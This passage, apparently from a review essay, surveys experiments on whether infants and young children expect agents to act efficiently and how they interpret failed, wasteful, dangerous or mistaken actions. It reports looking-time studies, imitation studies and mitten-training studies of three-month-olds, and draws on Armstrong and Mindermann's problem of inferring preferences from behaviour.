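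The infants could not have relied on how often the agent approached each goal, because it accepted and refused each equally often. They probably weren't responding to a single visual feature either, because they reacted similarly in three experiments where the effort required depended on different things: the height of a barrier, the steepness of a ramp and the width of a gap. The refusals also count against the explanation that the agent climbed barriers because it enjoyed climbing, since such an agent would have no reason to back away from the highest one.

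These infants seem to have judged what the agent wanted, and not only how it would move. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they must have assumed that the planner weighs rewards against costs, and used that assumption to learn about the reward function.

### Danger, teamwork and information

Walking along a cliff edge takes no more effort than walking along a kerb, but most people avoid it because they could fall. Liu and colleagues tested whether infants expect others to avoid danger by showing them an agent that jumped over trenches. The jumps were identical and always succeeded, but the trenches differed in depth. Thirteen-month-olds expected the agent to prefer a goal for which it had risked a deeper fall. Other infants of that age looked longer when the agent jumped a deep trench to reach its target when it could have jumped a shallow one.

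In both experiments, the infants had first seen a ball break after falling into the deeper trenches, so they might have connected deep trenches with breakage. A third experiment used a soft ball that deformed and then recovered its shape, and the infants still looked longer at the jump over the deep trench. When a star drew attention to each trench and no agent jumped, they did not look longer at the deep one. Ten-month-olds looked longer at the deeper jump in one study but not when it was repeated, and they did not infer value from danger.

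Infants could account for danger in two ways. They might treat a deep trench as an extra cost of the action, like a steep slope. Or they might consider what would happen if the jump failed, and weight each possible outcome by its probability:

utility = Σ P(outcome | action) × reward(outcome) − cost of the action

For example, suppose the goal is worth 10, making a jump lowers utility by 1, and one jump in twenty fails. If a fall into the shallow trench is worth −2, the shallow jump has a utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 − 1 = 8.4. If a fall into the deep trench is worth −100, the deep jump has a utility of only 3.5. The second method requires infants to imagine falls they never saw this agent suffer. Both methods predict the same looking times here, so the experiments don't show which one infants use.

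Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, tested whether infants also expect teamwork to be efficient. They showed 32 fourteen-month-olds animations in which one figure pushed a ball through a gap in a wall and a second figure carried it to a pile. For half the infants, the inefficient clip contained a needless detour by one figure. For the other half, each figure took the shortest route for its own part, but using a different gap would have shortened their combined route. In the efficient clips, the figures moved in exactly the same way, but different barriers made the route necessary. Both groups looked longer at the inefficient clip. Since neither figure wasted effort on its own part in the second group's clip, those infants must have considered how the first figure's choice affected the second. The results from younger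 infants were inconclusive.

Infants may also expect agents to search efficiently, though this is the least secure of the extensions. In an experiment in a doctoral thesis, Varga (2024), *Intuiting Informavores*, an agent has lost sight of an object that could be in any of three boxes. It can climb down to either of two equally distant platforms, one with a view of two boxes and the other with a view of only one. The 24 fourteen-month-olds looked longer on average when the agent chose the poorer view, but the whole difference came from the infants who saw that choice first. They looked at it for 17.4 seconds and at the better choice for 8.8, while those who saw the better choice first looked at each for between 14 and 15 seconds. Infants often look longer at whichever test clip comes first, which could have added to the effect in one group and cancelled it in the other.

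The table compares the experiments for which suitable figures are available. Each d uses the standard deviation of the difference between an infant's two looking times.

| What infants looked at longer | Age | Infants | Looking time at the unexpected and expected clips (seconds) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needlessly high jump by a previously efficient agent | 6 months | 20 | 16.2, 11.4 | 0.70 |
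| Needlessly high jump by a previously inefficient agent | 6 months | 20 | 12.5, 10.2 | 0.63 |
| Choice of the goal for which the agent had risked less | 13 months | 32 | 24.6, 21.5 | 0.38 |
| Jump over the deeper trench | 13 months | 30 | 26.5, 21.6 | 0.43 |
| Jump over the deeper trench, with a soft ball | 12–15 months | 42 | 22.4, 17.6 | 0.47 |
| One figure's needless detour | 14 months | 16 | 15.4, 9.8 | 0.56 |
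| Two figures' needlessly long combined route | 14 months | 16 | 9.9, 6.8 | 0.79 |
| Choice of the poorer view | 14 months | 24 | 16.1, 11.7 | 0.44 |

Liu and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.79, 0.88 and 0.96 for danger, but their formula gives values about twice as large as the one used here. On the scale used here, the effects are fairly modest. The largest effect in the table, for teamwork, comes from only 16 infants and has a 95% interval of 0.22 to 1.35, so it doesn't show that infants expect efficiency more strongly from teamwork than from individual action.

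### Shortest paths, motor skill or minds?

Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that an infant who expects things to take the shortest path has already identified a goal, because a path can be the shortest only to a particular destination. They are replying to the possible objection that this expectation is all infants have. They add that infants don't always expect the shortest path. The main evidence is a study they presented as a conference poster in 1998, which Gergely later described in more detail.

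In that study a rectangle crawls like a worm towards a circle on the far side of a wall. The wall has one gap, which is sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle has to squeeze through. In the test, the wall has a narrow gap on the direct route and a wide gap further away. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap, which suggests that they expected it to save effort. If they had expected it to take the shortest path, they should have looked longer at the detour through the wide gap.

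A control group had seen the rectangle squeeze through the gap even when it could easily have gone around the wall. In the test, these infants showed the opposite pattern and looked longer at the easy detour, so they seem to have expected the rectangle to keep squeezing through. Gergely suggests that the infants either credited it with a disposition, such as always squeezing when it can, or assumed that it had a good reason they hadn't noticed. The disposition resembles an unusual preference, and the unnoticed reason resembles a hidden constraint. In either case, the infants would not be treating the squeezing as a mistake.

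Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accept that infants see goals in the animations but deny that infants judge anything to be rational. In their view, infants recognise a goal from signs such as consistent movement towards a target, and expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements when conditions change. A ball that keeps jumping after the barrier has gone has failed to adjust. This account predicts the main result of the 1995 experiment as well as the efficiency account does. But the Premacks admit that no theory, including theirs, predicts which movements will make an infant see a goal. They ask, for instance, what infants would make of a ball that jumps higher than it needs to clear a barrier.

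Liu and Spelke's experiments partly answer that question by showing that infants find a needlessly high jump surprising. The Premacks could explain this by saying that the high jump is a poor adjustment to a low barrier. But the jump clears the barrier and reaches the goal, so its only fault is that it takes more effort than necessary. On the Premacks' explanation, motor competence would therefore include efficiency.

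Another disagreement is about whether infants attribute beliefs and desires to the agent. Gergely and colleagues at first concluded that infants take the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what an agent will do by treating it as rational and giving it beliefs and desires. The teleological stance is simpler, since an infant using it needs to represent only the world as it is and as it will be when the agent reaches its goal. The two accounts differ when an agent has a false belief. Suppose someone removes the barrier while the small circle isn't looking. An infant who attributes beliefs should expect the circle to jump, while one who considers only the real situation should expect it to move in a straight line. The circle had no false beliefs in the original experiments, so they can't distinguish the two accounts.

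Csibra and Gergely also proposed a test with autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If the teleological stance is just a short form of reasoning about minds, these children should also have difficulty with the jumping circle. They expected the children to pass, but had no results when they made the prediction in 1998.

By 14 months, infants seem to take some account of what an agent has seen. In two of Varga's other experiments, they looked longer when an agent went to look for an object whose location it already knew than when the agent was uncertain of the location. An infant who considered only the physical situation would have no reason to distinguish these searches. Zawidzki nevertheless argues that infants can pass tests of this general kind, including false-belief tests, without a concept of belief, by using an enhanced teleological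 stance.

Csibra and Gergely think that children later extend the teleological stance to include mental states. They compare this to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which gave every negative number a square root. An action based on a false belief makes sense only in the world as the agent imagines it. By inventing that imaginary world, the child can keep assuming that the agent is efficient. Similarly, some of the adults who saw Alice walk past the nearer doughnut shop suggested that she didn't know it was there.

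### What the expectation leaves open

These experiments support a narrow conclusion, that infants expect an agent with a given goal and set of constraints to choose the available action that reaches the goal with the least effort. The results on value add that infants expect an agent to exert more effort for a goal the agent values more. Neither expectation specifies which goals are worth having.

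The expectation of efficiency also doesn't specify what an efficient action minimizes. Infants react to path length, the height of a jump and the effort of squeezing, and by the second year to danger, a partner's extra work and a poor view. Liu and Spelke point out that the six-month-olds in their experiments may have considered only the length or indirectness of the path, without any idea of physical or mental effort. Csibra and Gergely suspect that infants estimate effort from rough signs, such as distance and the number of steps, because they don't yet know much about bodies. As a result, infants sometimes expect people to perform physically impossible movements when these would be the most efficient. Even an observer who knew all the relevant factors would need to know how to weigh them against each other, for example how much extra walking a safer path is worth.

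The expectation also does not specify how reliable agents are, so it supplies no value for β in noisy rationality. An infant's longer look at the inefficient action shows that the infant expected it less than the efficient one, but not whether the infant considered it slightly unlikely or almost impossible.

Some actions have no goal beyond the movement itself. Schachner and Carey (2013) note that when a movement is an inefficient way to reach a goal, this counts as evidence against that goal, yet people everywhere watch dances and rituals. A dancer who crosses the stage in circles is not trying and failing to reach the other side. To understand the dance, an observer must accept that the dancer may want the movement itself. But an observer who explains every action this way will never find one inefficient, since any movement is a perfect way of making that movement. This is Armstrong and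 Mindermann's greedy explanation, in which people want to do exactly what they do.

An observer who assumes that goals are usually end states and that agents pursue them efficiently can reject that explanation in most cases. They can also reject the indifferent explanation, in which actions serve no goal, and the double negative, in which agents choose the worst action by their own standards. Infants' expectations are therefore specific enough to rule out some of the strangest explanations of behaviour.

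They are much less helpful in separating mistakes from preferences. The Premacks complained that if infants saw goals only in rational action, they could have no idea of an irrational agent. An observer who expects efficiency can notice that an action is odd for a particular goal, but can respond by changing the goal, looking for a hidden obstacle, supposing a false belief or concluding that the agent has blundered. Someone who sees the commuter get off two stops early can tell that this is a poor way to get home quickly, but needs a further assumption to decide whether the commuter likes the walk or misread the station sign.

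## What infants and children make of failure and inefficiency

An onlooker who decides that the commuter misread the station sign judges both that he was trying to get home quickly and that he failed because of an error, rather than bad luck, exhaustion or a lack of effort. Children can recognise the goal of a failed action by 18 months, and perhaps much earlier, but they seem to take years longer to recognise an error in someone's choices.

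### Goals that nobody reached

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 18-month-olds, who were too young to describe what they had seen. An adult tried and failed to do something with each of five specially made objects. For example, he tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart but his hand slipped off the end, and he tried to hang a loop on a prong but dropped it. He made three attempts with each object and gave no sign of failure in his face or words. The toddlers then had 20 seconds to play with the object.

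Toddlers who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five intended acts, about as many as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed (3.8). In the two control groups, toddlers completed 1.0 after the adult handled the objects without attempting anything and 1.2 after no demonstration. Each group had only ten toddlers, but the gap is large. Those who saw failures took only about a second longer to produce an act than those who saw successes, so they don't seem to have relied on trial and error.

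In a second experiment, 60 other toddlers saw either a person's hands or a machine's pincers slip off the dumbbell. Of those who saw the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. This seems to conflict with the animations, in which much younger infants see goals in circles and boxes. Toddlers may be less inclined to join in with a machine than with a person.

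Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suggest that toddlers could complete acts they have seen someone fail at without reading intentions. For example, a loop that keeps falling beside a prong draws attention to the fact that the loop fits on the prong. They repeated the experiment with 40 toddlers of about 19 months and added a group that saw each object before and after the successful act, while a screen hid the act itself. This group completed 48% of the acts, compared with 54% for toddlers who saw failed attempts, 76% for those who saw successes and 25% for those who saw aimless handling. In another experiment, toddlers who had only seen the relevant parts next to each other completed as many acts as those who had seen failed attempts.

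The near tie between 54% and 48% is weak evidence. With ten toddlers in each group, the true rate after failed attempts could be anywhere from 31 percentage points higher than after the hidden demonstration to 19 points lower. The toddlers' first actions are more of a problem for Meltzoff, because they began with the intended act 60% of the time after seeing a success but only 32% of the time after seeing a failed attempt. Huang and colleagues argue that toddlers who had worked out the adult's goal should have gone straight to it. But a toddler who knows the goal may still need to work out the movement, because they have never seen it done successfully.

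The failures were also easy to interpret. When the adult tried to push a button with a stick, he missed to the left, then to the right, then above. The misses surrounded the button, which made it the obvious target. If he had hit the same spot to the left every time, he would have seemed to be aiming there. Telling a consistent error from a different goal is a simple version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and these toddlers did not have to solve it.

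Twelve-month-olds seldom complete failed acts in Meltzoff's task, but infants of that age show some understanding of failure when researchers measure looking instead of imitation. Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, tested infants of 8, 10 and 12 months. According to Wik's (2021) review of such studies, *Teleological Stance*, the infants watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball and either grasp it or fail to. Once the barrier was gone, 10- and 12-month-olds looked longer if the person still reached in an arc, whether or not the earlier reaches had succeeded. Eight-month-olds did so only after successful reaches. In the same year, however, Kiley Hamlin, George Newman and Karen Wynn reported that eight-month-olds can infer an unfulfilled goal, so the age at which infants show this understanding probably depends on the task.

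### Won't, can't and "whoops"

Behne and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling versus unable*, tested whether infants respond differently to an adult who won't give them a toy and one who is trying but can't. Sometimes the adult teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she was unable to give it, for example because she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away, but six-month-olds were not. Call, Hare and colleagues found in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* that chimpanzees also behave differently towards people who won't give them food and people who can't.

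In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the unwilling adult doesn't want to give the infant the toy, while the unable adult wants to but does it badly. Nine-month-olds therefore respond to something like the difference between a preference and a failure. They had plenty of cues, though. Teasing looks quite different from fumbling, and infants who have experienced both may have learned that a toy usually arrives soon after a fumble.

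*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a measure of young children's social understanding, includes two tasks from earlier research, one on accidents and one on unusual tastes. In the first, an experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and a flap opens to reveal a fish. A child passes by pressing the button without flapping the top. In the second, the experimenter tastes broccoli and crackers, acts disgusted by the food the child prefers and pleased by the other, and then asks for some. A child who understands the experimenter's taste should hand over the food the child likes less. In earlier studies, children passed the first task at 12 months and the second at 18 months.

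Toddlers can therefore recognise an accident and accept that somebody likes a food they dislike themselves. In both tasks, however, the adult signals the answer, by saying "Whoops!" after an accident or "Yum!" to show that she likes the broccoli. People give no such signal when a social security number has raised the price they offer for chocolates.

### Making sense of a wasteful route

People who drop things usually look as if they have failed, but an agent that reaches its goal by a needlessly long route gives no such sign, so the observer has to explain the detour without that cue.

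Infants sometimes form no clear expectation about an agent they have seen act inefficiently. In the 1995 experiment with the jumping circle, this happened with infants who saw needless jumps from the start. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) think these infants could find no rational explanation for the jumps. Wik pooled 17 control conditions of this kind and found that the average difference in looking time between efficient and inefficient actions was close to zero (d = −0.07). In 36 conditions where the agent had first acted efficiently, infants looked longer at an inefficient action (d = 0.43).

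The control conditions provide evidence on whether infants see agents as irrational. An infant who thought the circle was bad at finding routes should expect it to keep making needless jumps, and so look longer when it finally moves in a straight line. On average, infants don't do this. But the average difference in looking time could be near zero because some infants expected more jumps and others expected a straight line. Infants who saw the rectangle squeeze through a gap for no reason did expect more squeezing, though they may have thought it liked to squeeze.

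Infants can also suppose that the agent had a reason they couldn't see, as when they expected an obstacle behind the screen, or conclude that the better route was too hard for this agent. In *Infants infer motor competence from differences in agent-specific relative action costs* (Pomiechowska and Csibra, 2022), 24 ten-month-olds watched two agents meet walls on the way to a target. Both agents jumped over a wall 2 units high. At a wall 4 units high, one agent jumped again, but the other walked around it. In the test, each agent jumped over a wall 8 units high. Infants looked longer on average when the agent that had walked around made this jump (27.7 seconds) than when the other agent did (21.0 seconds; d = 0.47). They had apparently inferred that high jumps were hard for the agent that had walked around and easy for the other.

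The infants might instead have noticed only that one agent had always jumped while the other had jumped half the time. To separate these explanations, Pomiechowska and Csibra repeated the experiment with walls of 0.5 and 8 units and a test wall of 4.25. Infants who track only how often each agent jumps should still be surprised when the agent that sometimes walked now jumps, but infants who consider effort should not, because a wall of 4.25 units might be low enough for that agent to jump. Pomiechowska and Csibra conclude from the two experiments that infants estimate how much effort an action takes for a particular agent.

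An infant can think an agent is a poor jumper and still think it rational. If high jumps are very tiring for the agent, its best choice is to walk around a wall rather than jump over it. The infant keeps the assumption that agents are efficient and changes its estimate of how much effort jumping takes this agent.

Adults can also decide that the agent wants the movement itself. In three experiments published in 2013, Schachner and Carey varied whether a movement looked intentional and whether it was an efficient way to achieve anything else. Adults concluded that the movement was the goal only when it was both intentional and inefficient. They therefore seem to treat a movement as its own goal only when they can't find an ordinary goal that it serves well.

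A wasteful action may also have a social purpose. Many rituals achieve nothing practical, yet taking part in them shows that people belong together. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, tested whether 15-month-olds take account of this. The infants watched two characters travel through mazes along equally long and complicated paths. One character took the shortest path available, while the other could have taken a much shorter one. Sixteen infants saw a third character follow each of the two along its path, and another 16 saw the third character only watch.

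The third character then approached one of the two. Infants who had seen it watch looked longer when it approached the inefficient character (17.5 seconds against 10.1), which suggests that they expected it to prefer the efficient one. Infants who had seen it follow instead looked longer when it approached the efficient character (21.4 seconds against 14.0).

The reversal makes sense if infants are sensitive to coincidences. Suppose a maze has one shortest path and 20 equally likely detours. Two characters who both want to save effort will take the shortest path even if neither influences the other, so their matching paths are hardly evidence of copying. But two characters who choose detours independently will match only one time in 20, so a match raises the odds of copying 20-fold. A character who copies a pointless detour probably cares about the one it is following. Bas and Mascaro caution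 that the infants may have found the inefficient character unpredictable without judging its efficiency. If the infants did notice the wasted effort, they still may not have seen the follower's detour as an error, because it kept the follower close to its leader.

### Choosing the worse of two goals

Agents can also go wrong by pursuing the less valuable of two goals, or the one that takes more effort to reach. An observer can see this as a mistake only if they expect agents to choose the better option. Ten-month-olds choose the better option themselves when they crawl towards the container that holds more crackers. In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) tested whether infants this age expect others to do the same.

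In the first experiment, 24 infants saw an agent repeatedly choose one kind of fruit over another, such as a banana over a strawberry. The agent then chose between one banana and three. If the infants had expected it to want more bananas, they should have looked longer when it took one. Instead, they looked somewhat longer when it took three (19.3 seconds versus 15.0), perhaps because a group of three was new.

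In the other two experiments, also with 24 infants each, the agent could choose between two identical bananas, one behind a low wall and one behind a high wall. Infants didn't reliably look longer when the agent jumped over the high wall. In the first version, they looked for an average of 29.9 seconds when it jumped the high wall and 27.1 when it jumped the low one. In the second, which had no sound effects, the averages were 21.0 and 25.5 seconds.

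Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that the infants may have seen the harder choice as reasonable. Jumping over the high wall makes sense if the agent wants that particular banana rather than just any banana. Infants of this age already infer that an agent values a goal more if it works harder to reach it, and by the same inference almost any harder choice would be a sign of a strong preference. The results don't show that the infants reasoned this way, since the infants might simply have failed to compare the two options.

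Results from slightly older infants are more mixed. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues, 2024), 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months watched an agent set off towards two identical balls, one nearer than the other. The video froze before the agent's choice became clear, and a camera recorded where the infants looked. Of the time they spent looking at the balls, 61% went to the nearer one. The data were 74 times more probable if infants favoured the nearer ball than if they had no preference.

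That could be just because they saw the nearer ball first. In a control condition without balls, infants spent 54% of their looking on the nearer of two doorways, which was not reliably different from half. But when Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues compared the 61% with the 54% directly, they found no evidence of a difference. The infants also favoured the nearer doorway while the animation was still running, even with nothing to reach. In 2013, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon found that 16-month-olds looked longer when a person chose between two identical objects and took the one that required more steps to get. Infants may therefore begin to expect the easier choice during their second year. The expectation may not extend to joint action. In *Infants do not use payoff information to infer individual goals in joint-action events*, Tatone, Schlingloff-Nemecz and Pomiechowska (2023) found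 that infants did not use payoffs to work out what each participant wanted.

### The lamp and the forehead

Infants sometimes copy an inefficient action, and psychologists have argued for more than 20 years about why. In the 1980s, Meltzoff found that many 14-month-olds copied an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with their forehead. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király varied whether the adult's hands were free. Some infants saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, while others saw her hands resting on the table. When given the lamp, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket. Each group had fewer than 15 infants.

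Gergely and his colleagues argued that infants understood the adult used her head because the blanket occupied her hands. The infants' own hands were free, so they had no need to copy her. When the adult's hands were also free, the infants inferred that she must have had a good reason for using her head. On this interpretation, infants who see an adult ignore an obviously easier method conclude that they have missed something, rather than that she is being silly.

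Markus Paulus and colleagues gave a simpler explanation in 2011. To touch a lamp with their forehead, infants have to lean forward and put their hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had her hands on the table, so infants could match her movement to one of their own, whereas the adult in the blanket moved in a way that infants can't. They tested 95 fourteen-month-olds with five versions of the demonstration and concluded that infants' ability to match the movement explained their copying better than any judgement about whether the adult's method was sensible.

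Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket distracts infants from what the adult does with her head. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two original conditions, the pattern reversed. If infants had been judging the adult's reasons, this change should have made no difference.

Király, Csibra and Gergely replied in 2013 that infants treat some demonstrations as lessons. They found that 14-month-olds copied unfamiliar methods only if the adult first showed that she was communicating with them. The motor explanation doesn't predict this, because infants can make the movement equally well either way. The attention explanation might, since an adult who addresses an infant also holds the infant's attention. Twelve-month-olds have also shown the original pattern in a task with no blanket, copying an adult's unusual method more often when she chose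 it freely than when a barrier forced her to use it. This makes it more likely that infants consider why an adult acts oddly, but the lamp experiment alone is poor evidence that they do.

Infants may also have a social reason to copy the adult. Bas and Mascaro mention that 16-month-olds expect two people who both light a lamp with their foreheads to be closer to each other than two people who use different methods.

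### Competence and blame

Toddlers use effort to judge people as well as to predict what they will do. By the age of two, they prefer to play with someone who gets a toy to work in a few attempts over someone who needs many. *Not So Innocent* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2015) found that when two people both refused to help, children still preferred the more competent one but thought the less competent one was nicer.

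This is good reasoning about effort. Suppose helping would take a skilled person 2 units of effort and a clumsy person 8. A skilled person who refuses must value helping at less than 2, but a clumsy person who refuses might value it at anything up to 8. The clumsy person may therefore be kind but find helping hard. As with the agent that walked around the high wall, children explain the behaviour by how much effort the alternative would have taken.

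Ignorance can excuse people too, but children take longer to apply this in what they say. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that children under four judge a person harshly for causing a bad outcome, even if the person meant no harm or had a false belief. Yet 15-month-olds made a more forgiving choice in Woo's experiments, which required no speech. They preferred a character who had evidently meant to open the right box but opened the wrong one after someone secretly swapped the contents. Toddlers may therefore recognise an ignorant mistake well before they can excuse it in words.

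### When children recognise irrationality

To see someone as irrational, an observer has to believe that the person wanted something, could have known a better way to get it, was able to use it, and still didn't. An adult who drops a loop doesn't fit this description, because they chose the right action but carried it out badly. Neither does someone who detours around a wall too high to jump, or someone who searches the wrong box because they didn't see the swap. An infant can explain all of these actions while assuming that everyone chooses as well as they can. The infant studies therefore provide no clear case of an infant judging anyone irrational.

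Meltzoff cites 1980 work by Thomas Shultz and colleagues showing that three-year-olds can tell intended actions from unintended and mistaken ones. The mistakes in that research were slips, such as stumbling over a tongue-twister. A child can understand a slip as noise in an otherwise sensible plan, much as an observer does under noisy rationality.

Weakness of will is harder to understand, because it requires the idea that a person could have resisted a desire. Tamar Kushnir and colleagues reported in 2015 that four-year-olds tended to say people can't choose to act against what they want, while six-year-olds more often said they can. A child who believes that nobody can resist a treat would see no lapse when Alice turns into the doughnut shop, because she is getting what she wanted. Children also have to learn how to avoid temptation. In 1983 Harriet and Walter Mischel found that at around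 age five, children begin to prefer covering up a treat they are waiting for instead of leaving it in view. Beth takes the same kind of precaution when she chooses the longer route.

Children seem to recognise bias later still. In 2005, Candice Mills and Frank Keil asked children to explain why someone might say something false that served their own interests. Children of about 11 or 12, like adults, accepted that the person might be lying or might be biased. Younger children accepted only lying. Lying is a fairly efficient way to pursue a goal, so the younger children were still explaining the false statement as a successful way to get something. By the time children accept bias as an explanation, they have heard adults discuss other people's faults for years and could easily have learned the idea from them, although its late appearance alone doesn't prove that they did.

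## Inborn or learned, and how reliable the infant findings are

Infants could have learned to expect efficient action by acting or by watching other people act, but not from what adults say, which is how older children may learn about bias. The expectation may also be weaker than the best-known experiments suggest, or some of their results may have been due to chance.

### Learning by doing

Many psychologists think infants come to understand other people's actions by performing similar ones. Much of the evidence comes from a method that Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. An infant watches a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys until the infant loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys, and the hand reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Six- and nine-month-olds look longer when the hand reaches for the other toy, even though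 the movement is familiar. They seem to have understood the earlier reaches as aimed at a particular toy.

This ability appears at about the age when infants start reaching for things themselves. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, describe several close matches between what infants can do and what they can predict. For example, infants can grasp large things with the whole hand before they can pinch small things between finger and thumb. In one experiment, infants of six, eight and ten months all looked ahead to a large ball when they saw a hand open for a whole-hand grasp. Only the two older groups looked ahead to a small ball when the hand was shaped for a pinch.

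A match in timing doesn't show that one skill causes the other, because both could depend on how mature the infant's brain is. Most of the evidence about young infants is of this kind, according to *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review of this research. To test for causation, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) changed what infants could do. Three-month-olds can swipe at a toy but can't pick it up, so the researchers gave them Velcro-covered mittens that the toys stuck to. Infants who played with the mittens before taking a test like Woodward's treated the reaches as aimed at a particular toy, but infants who took the test first did not. Later experiments found that watching somebody else use the mittens doesn't produce this effect.

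*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) raises two problems for the idea that infants learn about goals from their own actions. First, this idea doesn't explain how infants understand their own goals. If moving an arm gives an infant only sensations of light, sound and movement, the infant needs some way to interpret these as an attempt to get something, which is the ability that experience was supposed to provide. Second, infants understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier or climbing a hill. Robson and Kuhlmeier add that infants understand movements no human body could make.

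A defender could reply that infants first understand the actions they can perform and later extend this understanding to jumping balls by analogy. If so, infants too young to pick anything up should have no expectations about how efficiently other people reach.

### Three-month-olds and a missing barrier

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, tested this prediction with three groups of 20 three-month-olds. One group used sticky Velcro mittens to pick up toys, another wore mittens without Velcro and so couldn't pick them up, and the third had no training. All the infants then watched an actor reach in an arc over a barrier and pick up an object. In the test, the barrier was gone, and the actor either repeated the arc or reached straight for the object.

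Infants who had used sticky mittens looked longer at the needlessly arced reach (d = 0.60). The other two groups tended to look longer at the straight reach, perhaps because it was new, but neither difference was reliable.

Skerry and colleagues suggest that the mittens taught the infants what reaching is for, and that once the infants could identify the goal, they applied an expectation of efficiency that they already had. The training couldn't have taught them that an obstacle justifies a detour, because the toys lay on an open surface and the infants never had to reach around anything.

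In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) give another reason to doubt that the mittens teach infants what a goal is. Trained infants see a goal in another person's reach only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. An infant who had learned the general idea of a goal should see goals in other reaches too. Liu and colleagues think the mittens just make picking things up easier to understand. Lifting a ball normally depends on its weight and the force of the grip, which infants can't see, but with Velcro mittens, touching the ball is enough.

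If this is right, untrained infants should do better with an action that has an obvious effect as soon as the actor touches the object. Liu and colleagues ran five experiments with 152 untrained three-month-olds. In some, the actor picked up a ball. In others, she touched it with her fingertips, and it lit up and made a soft sound. The test again compared the old arc with a straight reach, with no barrier in the way.

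| What infants saw before the test | Infants | Looking at the needless arc and the straight reach (seconds) | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand reaches over a barrier and picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0, 16.8 | 36% |
| Bare hand reaches over a barrier and picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7, 8.0 | 4% |
| Hand reaches over a barrier and the ball lights up on contact | 20 | 15.4, 12.4 | under 0.1% |
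| The same, but the barrier is not in the way | 20 | 8.8, 10.1 | 3% |
| Hand reaches over a barrier but stops short, and the ball lights up half a second later | 20 | 15.3, 16.4 | 65% |
| Repeat: the ball lights up on contact | 26 | 12.2, 7.8 | under 0.1% |
| Repeat: the hand stops short and the ball lights up later | 26 | 11.4, 12.9 | 57% |

The repeat experiment is the best evidence of the expectation at this age. Liu and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and the researchers who tested the infants didn't know which version each infant was seeing. The evidence from the experiments on picking up the ball is much weaker. Infants looked reliably longer at the arc when the hand they saw was bare but not when it was gloved, yet the two results didn't differ reliably from each other. When Liu and colleagues combined the two experiments, the preference for the arc fell just short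 of the usual standard for a reliable result.

Even the clear results may not show an expectation of efficiency. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that infants might have reacted because an obstacle had disappeared from a familiar path, not because they saw the arc as wasteful. Unlike Liu and Spelke's work with six-month-olds, these experiments also didn't compare a large detour with a small one over the same barrier, so they don't show that three-month-olds think of effort as coming in degrees.

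### What three months of watching could teach

The infants in these experiments were about 107 days old on average. An infant who sees ten reaches an hour for eight hours a day will have seen more than 8,000 by that age. Liu and colleagues accept that infants might have learned from watching people in those months. The mitten experiments can't rule this out either, because the infants who received training had watched people for just as long.

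Infants also experience many actions directly, because adults pick them up, feed them and change them. Robson and Kuhlmeier report that infants as young as two months adjust their posture when their mother is about to do something to them. If they have learned what happens after an adult's arms approach, they could have learned other things about arms too.

Three-month-olds already have some experience of acting. *Newborns’ early attuning to hand‐to‐mouth coordinated actions* describes how fetuses in the last months of pregnancy increasingly open their mouths before their hands reach them. A three-month-old who bats a toy away has also caused a change by touching something. Testing infants before they can grasp therefore excludes less experience than it might seem to.

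Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out learning here, because an infant can expect a hand to move straight towards a ball without working out what anyone wants. Hands usually do move straight when nothing is in the way, and an infant could learn this as a fact about movement, just as it could learn that dropped spoons fall.

Two findings are harder to explain as learning from watching alone. Infants see people pick things up all day and rarely see a ball light up at a touch, yet three-month-olds showed a clearer expectation about the ball that lit up. If they had to learn about each kind of action by seeing it often, their expectation should have been clearer for picking things up. By six months, infants also expect a red ball with eyes to act efficiently, and an infant who had learned only how hands move would have no reason to expect this of a ball.

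Liu and Spelke consider whether infants start with narrow rules, such as that agents cross flat surfaces facing their goals, and learn a general principle of efficiency later. Infants could learn this principle between three and six months of age, but they would still need an inductive bias to treat hands and jumping balls as the same kind of thing.

Newborns would provide a better test, since they have had hardly any time to watch anyone. They look longer at events in which one object appears to make another move than at similar events without that appearance. This suggests that infants don't need months of experience to notice something about causes. But colliding objects have no goals, and when Liu and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019, no study had shown that newborns see people as causing things, which is a much simpler idea than that people act efficiently.

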